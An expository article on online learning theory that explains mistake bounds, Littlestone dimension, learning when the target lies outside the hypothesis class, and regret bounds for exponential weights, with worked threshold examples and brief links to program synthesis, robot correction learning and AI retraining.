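# Targets outside the hypothesis class: why online learning then promises low regret and not an end to mistakes

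## What does it mean for a target to lie outside the learner's class?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies prediction one case at a time. A learner answers a question, finds out the right answer and moves on to the next, with no separate training period. Spam filtering works roughly this way. Theorists judge the learner by counting its mistakes, and what they can guarantee depends heavily on whether the rule that determines the right answers is among those the learner considers. If it is, then for many sets of rules a good algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes and then no more. If it isn't, the general guarantees concern regret, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best single rule available to it, so a learner with low regret can keep making mistakes forever.

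### The protocol and the class

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out the usual formal version for yes-or-no questions. In each round, the learner receives a question, which is a point x in some domain, and predicts 0 or 1. It then hears whether the prediction was right, which reveals the correct answer because there are only two possibilities. The theory places no conditions on the questions, so they need not be typical or independent of one another, and an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can choose them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

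Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in *Online Learning* that, without some condition on the answers, whoever supplies them could declare every prediction wrong. No guarantee about the learner's performance would then be possible. The theory therefore adds a hypothesis class, H, which is the set of prediction rules that the learner considers. Each rule, or hypothesis, assigns 0 or 1 to every point of the domain.

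Suppose the domain is the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and the learner's class H contains nine threshold rules, one for each whole number a from 1 to 9. Each rule answers 1 on numbers that are at least a and 0 on smaller numbers. The rule with a = 1 always answers 1, and the rule with a = 9 always answers 0 because the domain stops at 8.

The target is whatever determines the corrections, usually a fixed rule but in some versions just a list of correct answers. A sequence of questions and answers is realizable if some hypothesis in H agrees with every answer. The agnostic setting does not assume realizability, so the answers may fit no hypothesis in H. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) gives the everyday example of decision trees of depth three. People choose small trees because they can read them, and nobody expects three yes-or-no tests to reproduce complicated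 data exactly. The sensible aim is to do almost as well as the best small tree.

### Halving

In the realizable case, a learner can work by elimination. It keeps the version space, which is the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every correction so far. The target never leaves this set. The simplest such algorithm, which *Online Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) calls Consistent, picks any member of the version space and uses it to predict. Each mistake eliminates at least the hypothesis picked, so the algorithm makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes.

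For the thresholds that is eight mistakes, and an unlucky learner can make all of them. Suppose the target is a = 1 and the learner always picks the largest surviving a. It begins with a = 9 and answers 0 to question 8, and the correction eliminates only a = 9. It then moves to a = 8 and gets question 7 wrong, which eliminates only a = 8, and so on down to question 1.

The Halving algorithm learns more from each mistake by taking a majority vote. It predicts the answer that most of the version space gives, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the version space. After M mistakes, at most |H| / 2^M hypotheses remain, and the target is always one of them. So 2^M ≤ |H|, which gives M ≤ log₂|H|. This bound holds for any questions in any order and for a sequence of any length.

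With nine thresholds, Halving makes at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 mistakes, so at most 3. It makes all three in the following run, where the target is a = 6 and ties are broken in favor of 0.

| Question | Values of a that give 1 | Values of a that give 0 | Prediction | Correct answer | Values of a left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 0 | 1 | 6, 7 |
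| 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

### Littlestone dimension and the Standard Optimal Algorithm

The size of a class can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Littlestone's example is the class of rules that answer 1 at exactly one point. With a million points, the logarithmic bound allows 19 mistakes, but Halving makes at most one. It follows the majority and predicts 0 until it reaches the point where the target answers 1, and the correction then identifies the target.

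A better measure is how long an opponent could keep the learner guessing. It uses complete binary trees with a question at every branching point and one branch for each answer, 0 or 1. A tree counts if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in H gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension of H, written d, is the depth of the deepest tree that counts. Littlestone spoke only of mistake trees and optimal mistake bounds. The name "Littlestone dimension" seems to have started with Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, according to a footnote in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

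For the thresholds, d is 3. A tree of depth 3 can have question 4 at the top, questions 2 and 6 below it, and questions 1, 3, 5 and 7 below those, and every path of answers through it fits some threshold. A tree of depth 4 would need sixteen different hypotheses, one for each path, and there are only nine.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes. The opponent starts at the top of the tree, asks the question there, declares the learner's prediction wrong and follows the branch for the opposite answer. It can repeat this step d times, forcing a mistake each time. The opponent doesn't need to choose a target beforehand, because the path ends at a hypothesis that fits every answer given, and this hypothesis can be the target.

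Littlestone also found an algorithm, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that never makes more than d mistakes. Like Halving, it maintains the version space V. When a question x arrives, it splits V into the hypotheses that give 0 and those that give 1, then predicts the answer of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension, regardless of which part has more members.

Every mistake lowers the dimension. Suppose V has dimension k. Neither part can have a dimension above k, because any tree that counts for a part also counts for V. The two parts can't both have dimension k, because putting x above a depth-k tree for each would give a tree of depth k + 1 for V. So at most one part has dimension k, and the algorithm predicts the answer given by the part with the larger dimension. If that prediction is wrong, the other part survives, and its dimension is at most k − 1. After d mistakes the dimension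 has dropped to 0. A version space of dimension 0 holds a single hypothesis, since any two that disagreed on some question would form a tree of depth 1. That hypothesis is the target, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

Halving can make more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Littlestone built a class of nine rules on eight points for which Halving may make three mistakes, while the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than two. On the first question in the bad sequence, five rules give 0 and four give 1. If the correct rule is among the five, the learner can be held to at most one further mistake, but if it is among the four, the learner may still make two. Halving predicts 0 because more rules give that answer, whereas the Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 1 because more mistakes could follow if the answer is 1.

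The best achievable bound is exactly d. Such an exact match is rare in learning theory, but Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, stress that it holds only for deterministic learners on realizable sequences. Randomising helps a little, but by Ben-David and colleagues' argument, an opponent can still force at least d/2 mistakes on average.

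### The last mistake

A mistake bound guarantees that the learner stops making mistakes after finitely many corrections. If the total can never exceed 3, for example, then either the learner makes no mistakes or one of them is the last. The bound does not limit how late the last mistake can come, because, as Littlestone observed, an opponent can repeat one question as often as it likes before moving to questions that the learner does not yet know how to answer.

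After questions 5 and 7 in the Halving run above, the learner has made two mistakes and its version space contains only a = 6 and a = 7. If question 8 then comes up a million times, the learner is right every time but learns nothing, because both thresholds give 1. If question 6 arrives next, the learner will predict 0. That is a third mistake if the target is a = 6, but it is correct if the target is a = 7, in which case the second mistake was the last. The learner can't tell from its million correct answers whether it has another mistake to come. It would know that it had finished if it had made as many mistakes as its mistake bound allows, but the opponent doesn't have to force that many.

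To be certain it has found the target, a learner needs a different kind of feedback. Littlestone compared his protocol with one in which the learner proposes a complete rule and is told either "yes", if it is the target, or a point where the two differ. Any learner with a mistake bound of M can find the target with M + 1 such queries, where the extra query is the one that gets the "yes". In the ordinary protocol, a learner that has found the target is never told so and only stops being corrected.

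Mistakes can also be guaranteed to stop when there is no bound on their number. Let the domain be all the natural numbers, with H the thresholds on them. The learner can answer 0 until its first mistake. If that mistake comes on question N, the threshold lies at N or below, so only finitely many candidates remain and Halving makes only finitely many more mistakes. But the opponent chooses N, so no number fixed in advance bounds the mistakes on every sequence. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, showed exactly when mistakes can be made to stop. If H has no infinitely deep tree of questions, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence, but if H has such a tree, an opponent can force a mistake in every round. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, asks a version of the same question, whether a physicist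 can make only finitely many errors in an endless search for the law of nature.

If the class is all thresholds on the real numbers between 0 and 1, an opponent can force a mistake in every round. The opponent asks about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie, declares the prediction wrong, and repeats this with the half that remains. After any number of rounds, some threshold still fits all the answers. So realizability alone doesn't guarantee that mistakes will end. The class must also be simple enough, and finite classes like the nine thresholds always are.

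### A target that no threshold matches

On the same eight points, the target could be the rule that answers 1 on 3, 4, 5 and 6 and 0 elsewhere. None of the nine thresholds matches this rule, because a threshold that has switched to 1 can't switch back to 0. This is so even though the rule is simple and the corrections are all true and consistent.

| Threshold a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
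|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points it gets wrong | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The best threshold is a = 3, which errs on 7 and 8, a quarter of the domain. If the questions keep cycling through the eight numbers, that rule makes two mistakes in every cycle and never improves. A learner that settles on any other threshold makes more mistakes per cycle. The proofs for Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm both rely on the target staying in the version space. Here the target is outside it from the start, and enough corrections will leave the version space empty.

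The mismatch can show only if someone asks about 7 or 8. Otherwise, a = 3 agrees with every answer, the sequence is realizable, and all the guarantees hold. The first question about 7 can come after any number of rounds.

Having a target outside the class is a different problem from having imperfect feedback, and in one respect a worse one. When the target is a threshold but each correction is independently false with probability γ, for any γ below one half, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a randomising learner which knows γ makes on average at most ln|H| / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))) mistakes, counted against the true threshold. With nine thresholds and a quarter of the corrections false, this bound is about 16, however long the sequence runs. When the target is the interval, even the best threshold is wrong a quarter of the time for ever, although no correction is ever false.

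A learner could also learn the interval by memorising eight separate answers, but it would then be using rules that are not thresholds, and so a larger class. In the fully agnostic setting, the answers need not follow any rule, and Ben-David and colleagues say that no finite bound on the number of mistakes exists there.

### Corrections to AI models

Developers improve AI models in a similar way. They find an input on which the model behaves badly, supply the behaviour they wanted, retrain the model and repeat. We can model this as the online protocol, with the inputs as questions, the behaviours that training could produce as H, and the intended behaviour as the target. The proofs above guarantee termination, which here means that the failures eventually run out, only if the intended behaviour is in H.

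Even then, Halving is only a loose match for retraining a neural network, since nobody keeps a list of all the networks that agree with the corrections so far. Its mistake bound might also be too large to be useful. A model with n bits of adjustable settings can express at most 2^n different rules, so the bound is n, which is many billions for a large model.

The essay *Low stakes alignment* considers AI systems whose individual decisions matter little. It argues that when the inputs change, such a system may behave poorly for a while, but continued retraining on the new data will eventually adapt it, and the total harm stays small because each decision can do only a little. The essay compares this to a regret bound rather than a mistake bound. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, satisfies a regret bound when the measure of error is convex (roughly bowl-shaped).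 For neural networks themselves, the essay acknowledges that one usually can't prove much of interest.

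## What happens to a learner that assumes the target is in its class when it is not?

When the target is outside the class, the guarantees for Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm no longer hold, although both algorithms can still be run. A learner that discards each hypothesis that makes a mistake may run out of hypotheses, which at least shows that something is wrong. If the learner only adjusts weights or probabilities, there may never be a clear sign.

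### Running out of hypotheses

Suppose Halving uses the same nine thresholds and predicts the labels of the numbers from 1 to 8 in order. The target labels 3, 4, 5 and 6 as 1 and all other numbers as 0.

| Question | Prediction | Correct answer | Values of a left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 to 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | none |

Halving makes only two mistakes, within its bound of three, so counting mistakes would not have revealed the problem. If the corrections are true, the empty version space shows that the target isn't a threshold, because a threshold target would still be in it. The corrections at 3 and 7 alone prove this, because no threshold outputs 1 on 3 and 0 on 7.

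If elimination ever proves that the target is outside the class, it also does so after only a few mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues give the empty class a Littlestone dimension of −1, which extends the argument for the Standard Optimal Algorithm by one step. Each mistake still lowers the dimension of the version space by at least 1, so mistake number d + 1, if it happens, leaves the version space empty. With the thresholds, any such proof comes after at most four mistakes.

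An empty version space proves that the target is outside the class only if every correction is true. Suppose the target is the threshold a = 6 and someone wrongly tells the learner that the answer to question 8 is 0. That leaves only a = 9. A true correction at 7 then empties the version space even though the target is in the class, and the learner can't tell whether the class or a correction is wrong.

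Neither algorithm has an instruction for question 8, when no hypotheses remain. The learner could stop and report the problem, or it could start again with all nine thresholds. If it restarts and the questions keep cycling through the eight numbers, Halving is wrong on half the questions (3, 4, 7 and 8) in every cycle from the second on, while the threshold a = 3 is wrong only at 7 and 8. Each restart discards the evidence that a = 3 was doing better than the others. To use that evidence, the learner has to keep hypotheses after they have erred, as the algorithms behind regret bounds do.

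### A checker that never accepts

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from specifications, have had to take empty version spaces seriously. In a common method, the synthesiser repeatedly proposes a program that is right on all the examples collected so far, and a checker either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples. This is close to Littlestone's protocol in which the learner proposes complete rules. The synthesiser is a proper learner, meaning that it proposes only members of the class.

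If every program in the class has a counterexample, the checker can never accept one. In a finite class, each rejection removes at least the program just proposed, so the synthesiser eventually runs out of programs and can report that the specification is unrealizable. The tool in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) can halt with this verdict when it exhausts its search space. In an infinite class, there may always be another program to try, so the loop can run forever.

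Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, found a way to prove, for some infinite classes, that no program in the class meets the specification. A grammar determines which programs are allowed, and a logical formula states what the program must do. In their example, the program must return the larger of x and y using only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. The grammar generates infinitely many expressions, but each is a linear function, αx + βy + c, and four inputs are enough to rule them all out. The answer at (0, 0) must be 0, so c = 0. The answers at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both be 1, so α = β = 1. But then the answer at (1, 1) is 2, and it should be 1.

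Their tool, Nope, has to find such an argument without being told in advance that the expressions are linear. It turns the grammar into a program that builds an expression through a series of arbitrary choices, so that every expression corresponds to some run. The program ends with an assertion that the expression is wrong on at least one of the inputs collected so far, and a standard program analyser tries to prove that this assertion always holds. In Hu and colleagues' illustration, Nope starts with only the input (0, 1). The analyser finds a run that violates the assertion by producing x + 1, which is right on (0, 1) but wrong on (0, 0). Nope adds (0, 0) to the inputs and tries again. In the fourth round it has all four inputs, and the analyser takes half a second to prove that no expression fits them.

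Nope proved 59 of 132 test problems unrealizable, using between one and nine inputs for each, and existing solvers proved none. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, Cyphert and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later tool, Nay, proved 70 of the same 132. No tool can prove every unrealizable problem unrealizable, because whether a specification is realizable is undecidable. A more specific obstacle, shown by Hu, Breck and colleagues, is that some problems are unrealizable even though, for every finite set of inputs, some program in the class is right on all of them.

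In *Automating Unrealizability Logic*, Nagy, Kim and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the task is to set x equal to y, but the grammar allows only programs that compare y with fixed numbers and set x to fixed numbers. One such program sets x to 5 if y is 5, to 3 if y is 3, and to 2 otherwise. For any finite list of inputs, one of these programs has the right answers written into it. But each program contains only finitely many numbers, so it fails once y is larger than all of them. If a learner used this class, its version space would never become empty. It could always find a hypothesis that fits every correction so far and still be wrong on each new value of y.

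No finite set of counterexamples can prove this problem unrealizable, so the proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. The key fact is that each program in the grammar has an upper bound on the values it can give x. Nagy and colleagues' tool, Wuldo, builds such proofs automatically if a person supplies the key fact, and it sometimes finds that fact without help. It relies on a proof system from *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) for reasoning about sets of programs.

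A verdict of "unrealizable" can be useful. If a synthesiser has found a program with one if-then-else and can prove that no program without one would work, then no solution uses fewer. The synthesiser can also respond to the verdict by extending the grammar step by step until it finds a solution, a strategy that *Example-Based Reasoning about the Realizability of Polymorphic Programs* (2024) describes. But the verdict alone does not identify what needs to change. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) tested a synthesiser on 123 unrealizable problems. A richer grammar would have helped with some of them, but the rest were unrealizable because of the fixed parts of the program, such as a precondition that is always false, and no change of grammar could have solved them.

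Sometimes the specification is at fault because it allows no valid output for certain inputs. Most solvers then report that it is unrealizable and produce no program, even if it makes sense for the remaining inputs. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) proposes still generating a program, which detects the inputs that have no valid output.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, Rosenblatt's early learning algorithm, does not eliminate hypotheses. For inputs with two coordinates, it keeps two weights and a bias, computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. If the prediction is wrong or the score is 0, it updates the weights and bias. When the correct answer is +1, it adds the input to the weights and 1 to the bias. When the correct answer is −1, it subtracts them instead.

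If some linear rule separates the two kinds of point, the corrections eventually stop. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) gives the classical bound of (R/γ)² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest point. The proof treats the bias as one more weight in the perceptron's weight vector w, and scales the separating rule v to length 1. Every correction increases the overlap w·v by at least γ, so after M corrections the overlap is at least Mγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because the perceptron corrects only when w gives the input the wrong sign or a score of zero. The length of w is therefore at most R√M. The overlap can't exceed this length, so Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

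The exclusive-or function (XOR) is outside the class of linear rules. It is +1 when its two inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. If each input is 1 or −1, any linear rule's scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as its scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To match XOR, the first two scores would have to be negative and the other two positive, so the sums could not be equal, and no linear rule can match it. The next table shows what the perceptron does on XOR when all its weights start at zero.

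| Point | Correct answer | Score | (w₁, w₂, b) after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | (0, −2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | −2 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

After four corrections the perceptron is back where it started, and if the points keep coming in this order it will need a correction at every step. Linear rules can do much better. The weights (−1, −1, 1), which the perceptron holds after the third correction, classify three of the four points correctly, the most any linear rule can, but the fourth correction replaces them.

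Without a separating v, the convergence proof can no longer show that w·v keeps growing. The bound on the length of w still holds, but it would allow the weights to grow without limit. Block and Levin's perceptron cycling theorem rules that out. When no linear rule separates the data, the length of w never exceeds its starting length plus a constant, as Harks (2026) states the theorem in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications*. The constant depends on the data but not on the starting weights or the order of the corrections. Despite the theorem's name, the weights need not repeat exactly. They must repeat in the XOR example, because a bounded region contains only finitely many whole-number weights and the points arrive in a fixed order. Harks proves that the weights also remain bounded under certain rules that choose each correction by a distorted score whose error is limited.

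Bounded weights also mean that the average correction shrinks towards zero, since the corrections sum to the net change in the weights. The perceptron still makes mistakes, but the corrections cancel out. The weights alone don't show this. A long run of mistakes doesn't prove that the data are inseparable either, because the learner isn't given γ, and separable data with a very small margin could also require many corrections.

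### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies every hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales so that the total is 1. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions eventually match the true probabilities. If the true hypothesis starts with probability zero, its probability remains zero whatever the evidence.

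Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. The learner assumes it is watching independent flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and it considers all biases equally likely beforehand. After h heads in N flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) to heads on the next flip.

Suppose the flips actually alternate, starting with heads. The learner's probability of heads settles at 1/2, which fits the data better than any other bias, but the learner misses the alternation, which would let it predict every flip. If it has to name the likelier outcome each time, it is wrong at least every second flip, because after each head, heads are one ahead, so it predicts heads and the next flip is tails. It also becomes very sure that the bias is close to 1/2. After 1,000 flips, its distribution over the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.016 around that value.

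On other sequences, the learner never settles. Suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run of heads, the rule gives a probability of exactly 2/3 for another head, but a longer run of tails follows. At the end of each run of tails, the probability it gives for another tail approaches 2/3 as the runs get longer. If the learner predicts the likelier outcome, it gets roughly the first third of each run wrong. Repeating the last outcome would make only one mistake per run, but no hypothesis about a fixed coin does that.

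The learner never gets an equivalent of the empty version space here. A coin with any bias strictly between 0 and 1 could produce any finite sequence, so no sequence rules it out. Looking for data that seem improbable under every hypothesis would not catch the alternating flips either, because a fair coin gives every sequence of the same length the same probability. Bayesian updating compares the hypotheses with one another, so it can clearly favor one even if all of them are false.

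### Robots that notice corrections they cannot explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner designed for targets outside its hypothesis class. A robot arm carries a cup while a person guides or pushes the arm to show what they want. The robot's hypotheses are different weightings, θ, of a few features of the movement, such as its speed and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. If the person cares about something else, such as keeping the cup away from their own body, no weighting is right, but an ordinary learner will still pick one.

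To remedy this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well it understands the person. In a common model of human behaviour, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the penalty the action receives under the weighting θ. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if β is large, they almost always choose an action with a low penalty. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with θ and treats it as a measure of confidence. If the estimated β is low for every θ, nothing in the class explains what the person is doing, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

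For pushes during a task, the robot needs a faster estimate. It calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push, u, did. Its confidence is then

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort to the person. If the robot knows about height above the table and the person pushes the arm straight down, the two pushes are nearly the same and confidence is high. If the person is trying to turn the cup upright and the arm merely dips as a side effect, a much smaller push would have produced the dip. The robot concludes that the person probably wanted something else, and hardly changes its weights.

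Twelve people tried both this cautious robot and one that trusts every correction. When they corrected something outside the hypothesis class, the cautious robot's movements were significantly closer to the desired ones. When the correction was inside the class, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong lesson but still hasn't learned what the person wanted, so the person may have to repeat the correction. The study was small and used simple movements with a handful of features.

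A later system, described in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), responds to a correction it cannot explain by asking the person to teach it the missing feature. The person does this by moving the robot's arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the robot may already have the feature but have learned it badly, for example because the laptop has always been in the same place. If the robot adds a new feature whenever it cannot explain a correction, its set of features grows without limit and it starts to pick up false correlations. The 2023 system therefore first checks whether the feature is missing or badly learned.

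Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find gaps in the demonstrations before anyone has to correct the robot. The demonstrations probably didn't specify a feature that varies widely between them, so the robot names that feature in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address it.

All this depends on the robot detecting that its hypotheses explain the person's behaviour poorly, and sometimes a wrong hypothesis explains it quite well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and from such a demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop was what mattered.

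Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, argue that this ambiguity is common, because dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, its path and its distance from the table's edge. They suggest holding the robot's motion fixed and moving the objects instead. In a test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered from corrections to the arm. When the corrections moved the laptop, one model learned something close to the right rule. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

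Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues call this the most serious limitation of their method, and expect it to get worse as hypothesis classes become more expressive. They hope that with enough varied input, no wrong hypothesis will explain all of it. That is reasonable for a class as restricted as the thresholds, where two well-chosen corrections are enough. It fails for a class like Nagy and colleagues' grammar, where any finite set of corrections fits some wrong program. A robot with such a class would always find an explanation, and more corrections would only change which one it found.

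## What does a regret bound promise, and which algorithm achieves it?

Over T rounds, the learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best hypothesis in H makes.

We identify the best hypothesis only after seeing all T answers, so regret compares the learner with a rule that nobody could have picked at the start. On a realizable sequence, the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, so the regret equals the learner's number of mistakes. On other sequences, even the best hypothesis may make many mistakes, and a regret bound doesn't limit how many.

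A useful regret bound has to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. A bound of √T, for instance, allows 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). In the long run, the learner's error rate is therefore no worse than that of the best hypothesis.

### Why the learner has to randomise

No deterministic learner can guarantee sublinear regret, even with only two hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues credit this observation to Cover (1965). Suppose one hypothesis always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and an adversary sees each of the learner's predictions before choosing the correct answer. The adversary makes every prediction wrong, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. Exactly one of the two hypotheses is wrong in each round, so together they make T mistakes, and one of them makes at most T/2.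 The regret is therefore at least T/2.

The argument also applies to the nine thresholds, because they include both constant rules (a = 9 and a = 1). It applies to any class with two different hypotheses, because the adversary can keep asking about a point where they disagree. The argument fails against the Standard Optimal Algorithm only when the sequence is realizable, because the adversary must then stay consistent with some hypothesis and eventually can no longer contradict the learner.

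Theorists get round Cover's argument by letting the learner randomise its predictions and requiring the adversary to fix each answer before it sees the prediction. Both conditions are needed, because otherwise the adversary could see the prediction or, if it knows that the learner uses a particular deterministic algorithm, work it out. The adversary may still know the algorithm, and even the probability p with which the learner is about to predict 1, but not the result of the random draw.

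A learner that predicts 1 with probability p errs with probability 1 − p if the answer is 1 and with probability p if it is 0. If it tosses a fair coin every time, it makes T/2 mistakes on average whatever the adversary does. Its regret can still be high, because if every answer is 1, the constant rule that always predicts 1 makes no mistakes. To keep regret low, the learner has to shift its probabilities towards the hypotheses that have done well, but not so sharply that the adversary can exploit the shift.

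From here on, the learner's mistake count is an average over its own random draws. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) measures performance this way and makes no assumptions about how the answers arise, so its guarantees hold for every sequence.

Randomising can reduce the number of mistakes by at most a factor of two. Any randomised learner can be made deterministic by having it always predict the answer it was more likely to give, and whenever the deterministic version errs, the randomised one would have erred with probability at least one half. Filmus and colleagues point out that this factor matters a great deal here, because a randomised learner that errs 25% of the time might correspond to a deterministic one that errs 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

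### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm with sublinear regret treats each of N hypotheses as an expert and keeps a weight for each one. It works as follows.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up the weights of the experts that answer 1 and divide by the total weight. Predict 1 with this probability.
3. When the correct answer arrives, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where the learning rate η is a positive number chosen in advance. Leave the other weights alone.
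4. Go back to step 2 for the next question.

This algorithm is known as exponential weights, Hedge or weighted majority. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994).

If η is very large, a single mistake cuts an expert's weight to almost zero, so the algorithm behaves as if it eliminated that expert. If η is small, a mistake cuts the weight only a little, so even after every expert has made mistakes, the weights still reflect which ones have done better, information that Halving lost when it restarted.

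A Bayesian learner would compute the same weights if it assumed that one expert was right except for random errors at a rate γ, where γ/(1 − γ) = e^(−η). But the regret bound doesn't depend on this or any other assumption about the answers.

### The proof

The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts. If the learner makes many mistakes, the total falls a long way. But it can't fall below the weight of the best expert, so the learner can't make many more mistakes than that expert.

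Let W_t be the total weight after t rounds, with W₀ = N. Let ℓ_t be the share of the weight that belongs to experts who are wrong in round t, which is also the probability that the learner errs in that round. The learner's expected number of mistakes, L, is therefore the sum of all the ℓ_t. The update leaves a share 1 − ℓ_t of the weight untouched and multiplies the rest by e^(−η), so

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 − ℓ_t + ℓ_t e^(−η)).

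A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives

1 − ℓ + ℓe^(−η) ≤ e^(−ηℓ + η²/8).

To see why, we can treat the logarithm of the left side as a function of η. At η = 0, its value is 0 and its slope is −ℓ. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most −ηℓ + η²/8.

Applying the inequality in each of the T rounds gives

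W_T ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

If the best expert makes L* mistakes, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the total is at least that. Combining the two facts, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large if η is too small, because the learner then takes too long to favour the best expert. The second is large if η is too big, because the learner then overreacts to individual answers. The two are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which also minimises their sum, and the bound becomes

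L − L* ≤ √(½ T ln N).

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of experts, so squaring that number raises the bound by a factor of only √2. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* also tracks the total weight but uses a looser inequality, which gives a bound of √(2T ln N), twice as large.

The best η depends on T, which the learner might not know. The learner can't keep η fixed, because the term ηT/8 would grow in proportion to T. A common remedy, which Filmus and colleagues describe, is to start with the guess T = 2, then double the guess and restart the algorithm each time the sequence outlasts it. The regret bound for each stretch is √2 times the bound for the one before, so the total regret is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known T and still grows like √T.

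### What the bound means for the thresholds

Suppose the target is again the rule that answers 1 on 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the questions cycle through the numbers from 1 to 8. The best threshold, a = 3, makes two mistakes per cycle. With N = 9, exponential weights gives the following guarantees.

| Rounds T | Mistakes of the best threshold | Learner's expected extra mistakes, at most | Learner's expected error rate, at most |
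|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 94 | 26.2% |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 938 | 25.12% |
| 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,965 | 25.04% |

With T = 8,000, η is about 0.047, so each mistake reduces a threshold's weight by a little under 5%. After 100 cycles, a = 3 has made 200 mistakes, and the next-best thresholds, a = 2 and a = 4, have made 300 each. By then, a = 3 has about 98% of the total weight.

On this sequence, the learner makes only about 48 more mistakes in expectation than the best threshold, roughly half of what the bound allows. Almost all of the 48 come from the term (ln N)/η, which accounts for the mistakes made while finding the best threshold. The other term covers the case where the experts stay evenly split, which would keep the learner's predictions close to coin tosses. Here the learner soon follows a = 3 almost every time, so it makes hardly any extra mistakes of that kind.

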